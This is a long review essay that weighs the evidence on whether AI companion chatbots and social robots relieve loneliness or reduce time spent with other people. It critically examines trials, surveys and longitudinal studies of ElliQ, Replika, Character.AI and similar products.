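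Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, trace the New York figure to 107 people and report a more modest survey. Of 173 users, 80% said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. The survey had no control group, the 38% of users who didn't respond had used the robot less, and the manufacturer's chief executive is a co-author. They also describe having ElliQ ask the survey questions itself, which may have made users reluctant to say it wasn't helping.

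A randomised trial in and around Tokyo offers firmer evidence. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, gave a small talking robot to half of a group of lonely people who lived alone and had an average age of 82. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the group without one, on a scale from 20 to 80. That is roughly 0.3 SD, using the SD the researchers assumed when planning the trial. Contact with friends and family did not change significantly, though with only 34 people in each group the trial could easily have missed a modest change in either direction. Taken at face value, the results fit the argument from comfort, because people felt less lonely without much change in their social lives.

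However, trained operators working in shifts, day and night, wrote most of the robot's replies. The trial therefore shows that lonely people benefit from kind attention delivered through a robot, but it is weaker evidence that they would benefit from a machine that writes its own replies.

### Who stops visiting?

Critics reply that this defence covers only the effect on each lonely person. When an old man is lonely, his children are under pressure to ring and his local authority is under pressure to pay for someone to visit. If a robot makes him seem content, that pressure eases, and the visits may be the first thing cut when money or time runs short. Robots could then comfort their individual owners while old people as a group received less human care.

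There are signs of the incentive. Olsen called ElliQ cost-effective compared with other efforts to help older people. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) notes that some American states subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes. Texas has put $5 million into a research programme on ageing technology that aims partly to ease the demands on family caregivers. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of a companion robot in which older people in London and Osaka valued the potential company but worried that the robot would replace human contact.

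None of this shows that anyone has received fewer visits. Defenders can also argue that the pressure was achieving little before the robots arrived. Grohol cites a World Health Organization survey in which between 35.5% and 50.3% of serious cases of mental illness in high-income countries had gone untreated in the previous year. Easing a caregiver's load doesn't necessarily reduce contact, either. A daughter who no longer has to ring about her father's pills might ring to talk instead, though she might also stop ringing.

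Researchers could test whether companions bring people together by counting visits and calls, but they have mostly measured how people feel. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of older people and found that loneliness generally fell after they began using a conversational agent. None of the studies used a validated measure of social isolation, so users could have reported less loneliness even if their visitors had stopped coming. A university in Texas is now recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The study should show how they use it, but eight weeks is probably too short for their families or local services to change how often they visit.

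## The case that the effect depends on the user and the product

Critics and defenders of AI companions may both be right, but about different people. On this third view, a companion can keep one person at home and help another make friends, so a study that reports only an average may miss both effects. The view is easy to accept, since few things affect everyone alike, but it is harder to say which people benefit, and from which companions.

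### Who should gain most?

The best-developed accounts of who gains most focus on how many human ties a person already has. The social compensation hypothesis, which underlies much of the optimistic case, predicts that isolated people gain most because they lack the most social connection. The rival social enhancement hypothesis, also called "the rich get richer", predicts that well-connected people gain most because they have friends and family with whom they can use the help.

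Suppose a widower with nobody to confide in and a woman with six close friends both use a companion for a month. If compensation is right, his well-being might rise by 4 points and hers by 1. If enhancement is right, hers might rise by 4 and his by 1. The average gain is 2.5 points either way, so researchers can tell the theories apart only by checking whether the gain changes with the number of ties. A simple model does this:

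$$\text{well-being} = a + bC + cN + d(C \times N)$$

Here C is 1 for people who use a companion and 0 for everyone else, and N is the number of people they can confide in. The difference a companion makes is b + dN. Compensation predicts a negative d, and enhancement predicts a positive one.

SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) recounts a precedent for enhancement in research on the early internet. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they went back to the same households, most of the harm had faded. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. The comparison with AI companions is loose, because people in 1990s chat rooms were talking to other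 people.

The evidence on AI companions is mixed. The survey of older adults in Guangzhou fitted compensation, since the gap in loneliness between users and non-users was widest among people with weak human ties. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, found the reverse among 1,200 Chinese students surveyed three times in one semester. Students who felt more supported by chatbots mid-semester were less lonely at the end, but only if they had begun the semester with strong support from family and friends. For these students, each extra SD of perceived chatbot support went with 0.29 SD less loneliness, compared with 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero, for students with little human support.

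Hu's result needs some caution. Chatbot support clearly predicted loneliness only between the second and third surveys, not between the first two. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported share of students above the depression screening threshold jumped from 55% to 73% between the second and third surveys, even though the average depression score and the spread of scores hardly changed.

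### The Stanford study of Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, looked more closely at how people use companions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters, and 237 of them also donated 4,664 chat sessions. (The June 2025 preprint gave 244 donors and 4,363 sessions, and some press coverage repeats those numbers.)

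The researchers measured companionship use in three ways and got very different results. When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of users chose the social option. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when they described the relationship in a few keywords. Among the users who donated their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

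The first measure is flawed because its social option covered both seeing chatbots as human-like company and "using chatbots to strengthen social interactions with other people", according to the published supplement. Someone who rehearses asking a classmate to lunch and someone who has stopped seeing classmates could both have chosen this option.

Seven questions measured intensity, including daily chatting time, the number of chatbots a user could confide in, and whether the user would be sorry to lose them. Another seven measured self-disclosure, or how willing users were to share personal thoughts and feelings with a chatbot. The well-being score averaged six answers about life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

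More intensive users reported higher well-being. But among people who used chatbots equally intensively, those who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than the rest. The gap was 0.32 points with the keyword measure, and donors with a larger share of companionship chats also had lower well-being. The paper calls these figures standardised, but its intercepts suggest that they are points on the well-being scale rather than standard deviations. When the researchers controlled for how many confidants people had instead of how intensively they used chatbots, the gap was 0.22 points and only just statistically significant.

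The paper reports that the link between companionship use and low well-being was stronger among intensive users. The gap widened because heavier use went with higher well-being among people with other main reasons for use. For them, each unit of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being, while for companionship users it made practically no difference (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Heavy companionship users therefore did about as well as light ones.

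Companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots did report lower well-being, by 0.30 points per unit of self-disclosure. However, this pattern and the previous one were significant only with the main-reason measure, which rests on about 130 companionship users, and not with the keyword measure.

### How human support altered the results

People with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Having one standard deviation fewer confidants was associated with a likelihood about three percentage points higher. People with fewer confidants were also more willing to confide in chatbots.

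But the number of confidants did not clearly change how companionship use related to well-being. The estimate of d was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28), which leans towards enhancement. Further tests by Zhang and colleagues favoured a model without this interaction. The interval is still compatible with a moderate effect in either direction among companionship users.

When the researchers replaced companionship use with intensity of use, d was −0.11, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They take this to mean that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human ties. But the same result can also be read as showing that heavy use was most strongly associated with higher well-being among people with the fewest confidants, as we would expect if chatbots compensate for a lack of human ties.

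The university's press release, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), gives nearly the opposite impression, reporting that intense use went with poor well-being among people with smaller social networks, especially if they wanted companionship. The preprint's abstract also said that companionship use looked worse for people without strong human support, but the final paper found no evidence of that.

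### Cause or selection

None of these correlations shows how companions affect people. Miserable people may turn to a chatbot for company, and may confide more because they have more to confide. The well-being score makes it harder to separate cause from effect, because half of its questions are about loneliness, support and belonging. People who use a chatbot because they lack company will score badly on those questions even if the chatbot does them no harm.

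The sample also included only current users, so it left out people who deleted the app after making friends and people who quit because it made them feel worse. Their absence could bias the result in either direction.

Following people over time helps show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it. *Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. That study suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots and that doing so may make them lonelier. If so, the Stanford correlation arises partly because lonely people choose chatbots and partly because chatbots make them lonelier, in unknown proportions.

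### Could companions widen social inequality?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), by the Singapore-based researchers Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, bases its warning on the rich-get-richer idea. According to SmarterArticles' summary of the argument, people with strong ties use companions to supplement those ties, perhaps by rehearsing a difficult conversation or coping with stress until a friend is free. People who are isolated, or who can't get mental health care, are more likely to use companions in place of human contact. They then get less practice with people and lose social skills, which makes them more dependent on the companion.

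The paper uses a model from safety science in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. It identifies regulation as the most pressing gap, because many countries treat companions as ordinary consumer apps. It recommends age-appropriate design, limits on emotionally manipulative features, mandatory procedures for users in crisis, and more support for contact between people.

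This framework organises existing evidence and does not report a new trial. The Stanford study partly supports its account of who turns to companions, finding that people with fewer confidants were a little more likely to seek companionship. There is much less evidence for its account of what happens next, because researchers have yet to document that companions erode social skills.

Inequality can also grow without anyone being harmed. Hu's less supported students did not become lonelier when they felt supported by chatbots, but they didn't share in the apparent benefit either. If that pattern is real, restricting companions would narrow the gap by taking the benefit away from the better-connected students, without helping the others. The case for restriction is stronger if isolated users end up worse off than they would have been without a companion. That depends on their alternative, which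 for some is a long wait for a therapist and for others might be a neighbour they would eventually have got to know.

### Sorting users into types

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, used a statistical model to identify groups among 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. Three quarters of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT. The model grouped people by how useful they found the AI, how enriching the exchange felt, how in step with the AI they felt, how capable of feeling they thought it was, and how much they saw it as part of themselves.

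Users fell into five profiles that differed mostly in degree. At one end, 8.3% of users treated the AI as an object and scored low on every measure. At the other, 6.5% were closely bonded to it and scored high on every measure, including practical usefulness, though even they were unsure whether it could feel.

The closely bonded users were the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, and the most detached were the loneliest, at 4.05. This does not fit the expectation that attachment to a chatbot goes with isolation. But the bonded group contained only about 30 people, and the profiles accounted for just 4% of the variation in loneliness. They accounted for 34% of the variation in how far people felt the AI met their need for closeness, which is unsurprising because the researchers had sorted people into profiles largely by how close they felt to the AI.

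The profiles are also little help in advising someone who hasn't used a chatbot yet. A doctor could ask a patient how many friends she has, but nobody can know how enriching she will find a chatbot until she has used one. Sahandi and Banks list eight earlier studies that sorted users of chatbots, voice assistants and other devices into between two and seven groups. Each study used its own criteria, from personality traits to whether the user treats the device as a servant or a master, so the groups can't simply be matched across studies.

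### Does "it depends" predict anything?

The third view can fit almost any result if its supporters don't make predictions. If lonely users improve, they can cite compensation, and if those users get worse, they can cite enhancement. The view becomes informative when its supporters specify in advance who will benefit, from which product, and on what measure. For example, they could predict that after two months with a companion, first-year students with no close friends on campus will spend fewer evenings with other people, while students who have such friends will spend more.

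Testing many possible moderators after the fact makes false positives more likely. Zhang and colleagues report eight tests of whether intensity, self-disclosure or human ties changed the link between companionship use and well-being. If none of these factors changed the link and the tests were independent, there would be about a 34% chance of at least one result reaching the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). Two of the eight results reached it. After a standard correction for eight tests, the result for self-disclosure (p = 0.002) would remain significant, but the one for intensity (p = 0.014) would not.

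A trial that tested a prediction made in advance would avoid this problem, but it would have to be large. Detecting a difference in effect between two equal-sized groups, such as lonely and non-lonely people, takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size.

These studies did even less to test whether the product matters. Everyone in the Stanford study used Character.AI, and Sahandi and Banks did not compare the products their participants used. Comparing the users of different products would not be enough, because people who choose Replika may already differ from people who choose ChatGPT. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, where they varied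 how strongly an AI sought a relationship.

Human ties have appeared as a moderator in more than one study, but the Guangzhou survey and Hu's study have conflicting results about who benefits. The two studies differ in age group, measures and design, any of which might explain the conflict. Heavy reliance on a companion has also been linked to worse outcomes more than once. The more dependent users in Guangzhou were lonelier, and the Stanford study found its widest well-being gap among intensive users. But dependence and intensity are different things, and weekly hours of use did not significantly predict loneliness in Sahandi and Banks's data. Only the Stanford study supports self-disclosure as a moderator. A lonely person can't yet use these findings to predict whether a companion would help them.

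## Do companions relieve loneliness, and for how long?

On average, people feel slightly less lonely right after chatting with an AI companion. But trials lasting two weeks or more have found little or no lasting change, and a year-long study found hints of harm.

### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

The best evidence of quick relief comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in revised form in 2026. The researchers also read app-store reviews and found that 19.5% of Replika's mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika's average rating was 4.7 stars in the reviews that mentioned loneliness and 4.0 in the rest. These findings were a good reason to run an experiment but are not much evidence in themselves, since people who feel no better may delete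 an app without reviewing it.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited about 600 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some chatted with Jessie, a bot that ran on a version of GPT-3, and some chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. Others chatted with a fellow participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after the activity.

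| Activity | People | Before | After | Change | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a bot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | −0.25 |
| Chat with a bot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 | −0.30 |
| Chat with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | −0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | +0.15 |

Talking to the bot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, but the person was a stranger earning the same $3 for the same task, and a stranger is easier to match than a friend. The comparison with doing nothing exaggerates the bot's benefit, because a quarter of an hour with no phone and no company made people lonelier. The evidence that the bot worked better than YouTube is also weak. Loneliness clearly fell in the bot group, while the fall among the 37 YouTube viewers narrowly missed statistical significance,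 but that doesn't establish that the two small groups differed. More than half of the original recruits failed a check on whether they had understood the task. The main analysis excludes them, but the pattern was the same when the researchers included them.

### Feeling heard

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested why the chats help. Participants spent 15 minutes with one of three GPT-4 bots: a warmer version of Jessie, an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional, or a limited bot that did only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited bot.

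Participants also rated how much the bot made them feel heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes." Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. The researchers estimated that about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference in relief between Jessie and the assistant went along with the difference in feeling heard. How competent the bot seemed mattered much less.

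This is plausible, but the experiment randomised which bot people used, not how well they felt it listened. People rated their loneliness and the bot's listening at the end of the same session, so someone the chat had cheered up for another reason may have rated its listening more highly. The assistant was also colder than the ones people normally use. While it composed a reply, the screen read "Processing your request, please wait." The result doesn't show that Jessie would relieve loneliness better than ChatGPT as it usually behaves.

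Asking people how lonely they are just before a chat might reveal what the researchers hope to find, so a further experiment with 713 people measured loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness scores averaged 25.6 for Jessie's users and 36.9 for the limited bot's users, a difference of 0.40 SD. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), reports that neither distraction nor the chance to talk about oneself is enough to explain the relief.

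### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie could now remember earlier conversations, and 314 people completed all seven days. A control group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Among Jessie's users, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. It fell most on the first day, and by smaller, similar amounts on the other six.

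Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it did so in the control group too, so the decline is not by itself evidence that companions have a lasting effect. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-in itself caring.

The relief from chatting with Jessie does not appear to have built up over time. On both the second and fifth days, users who had just finished chatting scored 4.2 points lower on loneliness than the control group. Their average before each chat was close to the control group's level, so they seem to have come back each day about as lonely as if they had never used Jessie.

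The working paper's abstract said that the companion, Jessie, "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week." The journal's abstract says that it "consistently provides momentary reductions", which describes the data better. The results probably still overstate Jessie's benefit slightly, because people who were getting nothing from the chats had the most reason to leave. 23% of Jessie's users dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, though the researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts.

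### Two weeks with a stranger or with Sam

A trial at the University of British Columbia tested more directly whether daily relief leads to longer-lasting relief. Ruo-Ning Li reported it in a 2025 thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, and then in a 2026 journal article with four co-authors. Li recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many had just left their friends and families. For two weeks, each student either texted another first-year student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence about the day. They filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before they started and on day 15.

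Sam was a serious attempt at a good companion. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania helped give it a memory so it could pick up a conversation from days before. Its instructions drew on research into what makes a friend supportive, such as listening closely, acknowledging feelings and encouraging people to enjoy their good news.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted a chatbot named Sam did no better than those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day whether they texted Sam or a person, though the instructions asked for only one. Students who chatted with Sam did report less negative mood afterward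 than those who journaled.

Li had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it rated Sam as considerably more empathic than the human partners, so Sam didn't fail for lack of warmth. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li thinks this may explain the failure, because people feel that they matter when they give support as well as receive it, and they have no chance to support a chatbot.

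That would fit Turkle's view of friendship's demands, but Li's trial didn't test it, because nobody assigned students to give or withhold support. A fellow student differs from Sam in many other ways. She can say that she is homesick too and mean it, and she can bring her partner to a game night. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting. A better test would assign some students only to listen and others only to talk, then compare how lonely they felt.

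In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, an interview with Li, Hepburn reports that the chat rooms stayed open for an extra week. A third of the human pairs kept talking, 14% of Sam's users kept chatting with it, and 3% of the journal writers kept writing. About a third of the human pairs also swapped contact details.

The result for Sam doesn't rule out that chatbots reduce loneliness. Gizmodo mentions some improvement among Sam's users, which presumably fell short of statistical significance. With about 100 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD, the average improvement among Jessie's users straight after a chat. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as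 some of the elderly.

Other trials of a few weeks found similar results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games, and the chatbot did not significantly change loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant differences in loneliness between several versions of a chatbot over four weeks, though all 981 participants used one. The Tokyo robot trial found that loneliness fell after four weeks, but human operators wrote most of the robot's replies.

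### Six weeks with an app that sets tasks

The main exception is the six-week trial that De Freitas cited as evidence that companions can help people connect. It tested Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026) recruited 486 students at two American universities and a community college in the autumn of 2024. Half got the app and were told to use it at least twice a week, and the rest went on a waiting list.

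A session on Flourish begins with a question about how the user feels, followed by a conversation with Sunnie. The app then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, listing three good things that happened, walking outdoors, complimenting someone or having a more meaningful conversation than usual. Users earn badges and streaks for their activities, and a weekly report summarises their moods. If a student describes a lonely weekend, Sunnie may offer sympathy, as Sam did, and also suggest thanking the friend who rang on Sunday.

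Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, as one would hope while students get to know each other, but it fell faster among those with the app, who also reported a stronger sense of belonging. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the app's focus on real-world actions helped. If so, Flourish is more likely to be a scaffold than Jessie or Sam.

However, the extra fall was very small, at about 0.05 points on the loneliness scale every two weeks, or 0.15 points over the whole trial. That is roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, calculated from the published coefficients. It was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The trial had eight main measures of well-being, and although nearly all the estimated effects were improvements, none would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

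The trial also did not separate the effects of the activities, the chatbot, and the pleasant feeling of being in a study about well-being. When students described the app in their own words afterwards, 22% credited the chatbot with some benefit and only 8% credited the activities. Fewer than half used the app as often as instructed throughout the six weeks. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it.

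The Flourish and Sam results may not conflict. If Sam had lowered loneliness as much as Flourish did, Li's smaller trial would probably have missed it. The trials therefore don't establish that Flourish worked better because it, unlike Sam, sent students to other people. To find out whether the tasks matter, researchers would need to give some students Sunnie with the tasks and others Sunnie without them.

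### A year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed people for much longer, surveying adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so the figure would include both someone who asked ChatGPT about changing jobs and someone who chatted with Replika every night.

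Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, one of which was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the previous four months. People who reported more isolation on this question in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people whose chatbot use had gone up tended to report more isolation four months later.

The other measure was a broader scale of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

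Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that one questionnaire measures isolation, a feeling that comes and goes, while the other measures connection, which is closer to a stable view of oneself. After a bad winter, a woman may say she has felt very isolated and still describe herself as someone with people she can count on, because she has thought of herself that way for 20 years. A score that barely moves between surveys also leaves very little change for chatbot use to predict, so a small effect would be hard to see.

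The isolation result could also be a fluke. A single question is usually a noisier measure than a whole scale, and using two measures gives researchers two chances to find an effect. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and ask readers not to draw strong conclusions from it. They had not committed in advance to a single deciding test.

Even a solid result would leave the cause uncertain. Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as break-ups and house moves, but they could have missed slower changes, such as a friendship deteriorating. The Stanford survey of Character.AI users can't settle the question either, because it was done only once. The experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* offers some indirect support. People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, though most of them had mainly used it for work and other practical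 tasks.

### Why daily relief need not add up

A companion can reduce loneliness every evening for a month without the user being any less lonely at the end of it. Suppose that each chat lowers loneliness by *d* points, and that a fraction *r* of any relief is still there a day later. If someone chats daily, the relief left over just before each chat settles at a level *R*, where what fades overnight equals what the next chat adds:

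$$R = r(R + d), \quad \text{so} \quad R = \frac{rd}{1 - r}$$

Suppose *d* is 6 points, close to the average for Jessie. If half of the relief lasts until the next day, *R* is also 6, so a regular user is 6 points less lonely before she opens the app. If a tenth lasts, *R* is 0.7 points, which hardly anyone would notice. If none lasts, *R* is zero, however long she has been chatting.

If half the relief had lasted overnight in the week-long experiment, the gap between Jessie's users after a chat and the control group would have grown from 6 points on the first day to 9 on the second and nearly 12 on the fifth. The actual gap was 4.2 points on both the second and fifth days. Daily averages are noisy, so perhaps a fifth of the relief lasted overnight, but half looks very unlikely.

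It makes sense that the relief fades this fast, because an evening with Jessie adds nobody to a person's life. Texting a classmate for an evening may give them someone to sit with at the next lecture. A chat with a bot could also have a lasting benefit if it got the user to speak to someone, which was the aim of Flourish.

The amount of relief measured also depends on the questionnaire. If the 6 points of relief halved every three hours, they would average only about one point over a whole day. A measure of lasting loneliness would therefore detect very little of the relief that a measure of momentary loneliness detects right after a chat.

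The same arithmetic is also consistent with slow harm. Li calls a chatbot a "digital painkiller" because it dulls loneliness without treating the cause. Dunn compares it to potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving and has no other food, but a poor replacement for proper meals. Folk (2025), in *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings*, calls companions "social junk food". A companion that works like a painkiller would leave lasting loneliness unchanged, as Sam seems to have done, while one that works like junk food would make things worse if it replaced something better, as the year-long survey hints.

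A user would find it hard to tell which of these was happening to her. Suppose her companion gives her 6 points of relief every evening, but she occasionally turns down invitations because of it, and her underlying loneliness rises by 0.02 points a day. She could never feel a change that small, and she would be right to say that every chat helped. After a year she would be about 7 points lonelier than when she started, and the relief from each chat would no longer fully offset the increase. Researchers could detect this by asking users over many months how lonely they feel just before they open the app, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who don't have a companion.

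## Does AI use reduce time spent with other people?

People can see less of their friends without feeling any lonelier, so trials that measure only loneliness can't show whether AI takes time away from other people. Researchers asked the same question about the internet in the 1990s, and their answer changed within a few years.

### A scare about the internet

In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection and recorded how much they used the internet. Robert Kraut and colleagues published the first results as *Internet paradox* (1998), which covered 169 people during their first year or two online. The more people used the internet, the less they came to talk to the family members they lived with, the smaller their social circles became, and the lonelier and more depressed they grew. The title refers to the fact that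 this happened even though they used the internet heavily to communicate.

*Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that most of this harm had faded by early 1998, when the team surveyed the families again. Over two to three years, heavier internet use had no overall effect on family conversation or on the size of people's social circles. Depressive symptoms had at first risen with use but later fell with it, and only stress kept rising with use.

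Whether the scare about AI will pass too depends on why the internet's harm faded. The families may have learned to use the internet better, or it may have become a better place to find their friends. The number of Americans with home access more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so a teenager who had few friends online in 1995 could find many more of them there by 1998. Wider use of AI companions would not have the same effect, because a woman gets no closer to her friends when they all download Replika.

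The team also followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, published in 2002, reports that internet use in this group was generally associated with better social lives, though not for introverts. Heavier users also spent more time face to face with friends and family. As people got internet access, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. The episode is more useful for planning research on AI than for predicting AI's effects. Early results from new users can mislead, and so can the assumption that time spent on a new technology must come out of time with people.

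The team had planned this second study as a randomized experiment. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225 instead. Within six months, 94% of those offered free service had internet access, but so did 84% of those given money. With only a ten-point gap in access, the difference in outcomes between the groups would have been a tenth of the internet's real effect, and detecting it would have taken about a hundred times as many people. The researchers gave up on the experiment and compared heavier users with lighter ones.

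### Five or ten minutes a day

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Across all groups, people were socialising very slightly less by the end (a coefficient of −0.02, on a scale from 0 to 5). But the study had no group without a chatbot, so the fall may have had nothing to do with AI. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the changing seasons as other possible causes.

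Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks, which is probably too little to have displaced time with other people. Those who chatted for longer did socialise less, but they had chosen to go past the required five minutes, and some may have done so because they had nobody else around.

Comparisons between the versions are fairer because people did not choose their version. In one comparison, people who socialised little at the start were socialising less at the end if they had been assigned to personal conversations, which fits the critics' fears. But the effect was small and was one of dozens of results, so it needs to be tested in a separate trial.

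In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days on either Replika or word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. Compared with the word games, Replika made no significant difference to social health, which the researchers measured by asking, for example, whether people were happy with their friendships and felt they belonged in their community.

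That is mildly reassuring, but the questionnaire did not measure how much time people spent with others. The word games also took ten minutes a day, so if Replika reduces time with others simply by using up time, the games would reduce it equally, and comparing the two would hide the effect. The trial was also so small that it could easily have missed an effect of 0.3 SD.

One difference was that, after the first week, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The gap was about as large after the second week and had disappeared by the end of the third. Talking to Replika may have made them want more human company, as defenders of companions would hope, or it may have left them wanting something it couldn't supply. Participants reported what they wanted at that moment, but nobody recorded whether they then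 contacted a friend.

The more participants credited Replika with human qualities, such as consciousness or the capacity to love, the more they said it had affected their social interactions and relationships, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who treat a chatbot as having a mind use the same mental processes as they do with other people, so the experience carries over to their human relationships. However, participants who saw Replika as more humanlike did not score differently on the social health questionnaire. They may have been wrong that it was helping, or the questionnaire may have been too broad to detect the benefit.

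Few participants seem to have been naturally inclined to use an AI companion. Of the 65 Replika users who answered a survey four weeks after the trial, 14 had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players who had kept playing.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because its participants had chosen their chatbots and used them for much longer. The researchers, several of whom had worked on the earlier Stanford study, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. In the second survey, they asked how much time people had spent with others in person on a typical day in the past week, with six possible answers ranging from less than ten minutes to more than three hours.

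People who used chatbots more intensively reported less time with others. Each extra SD of intensity went with 0.17 SD less in-person time, and the figures for companionship use and self-disclosure were similar. Each extra SD of in-person time went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through time with other people:

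$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

A user whose intensity of chatbot use was one SD above average would have well-being about 0.02 SD lower through reduced in-person contact, a very small difference. The abstract says that less in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but the paper's results don't support this. The link between intensity and well-being that remained after accounting for in-person time was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that in-person time explained. This remaining link was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which does not show that it is zero.

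The timing is a bigger problem. Although the study lasted a year, the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so the answers about current chatbot use, time with people and well-being all come from the same sitting. A man whose closest friend moved away nine months into the study might see fewer people, feel worse and start talking to Character.AI every night. His answers in the second survey would fit the displacement theory, even though the chatbot hadn't reduced his time with other people.

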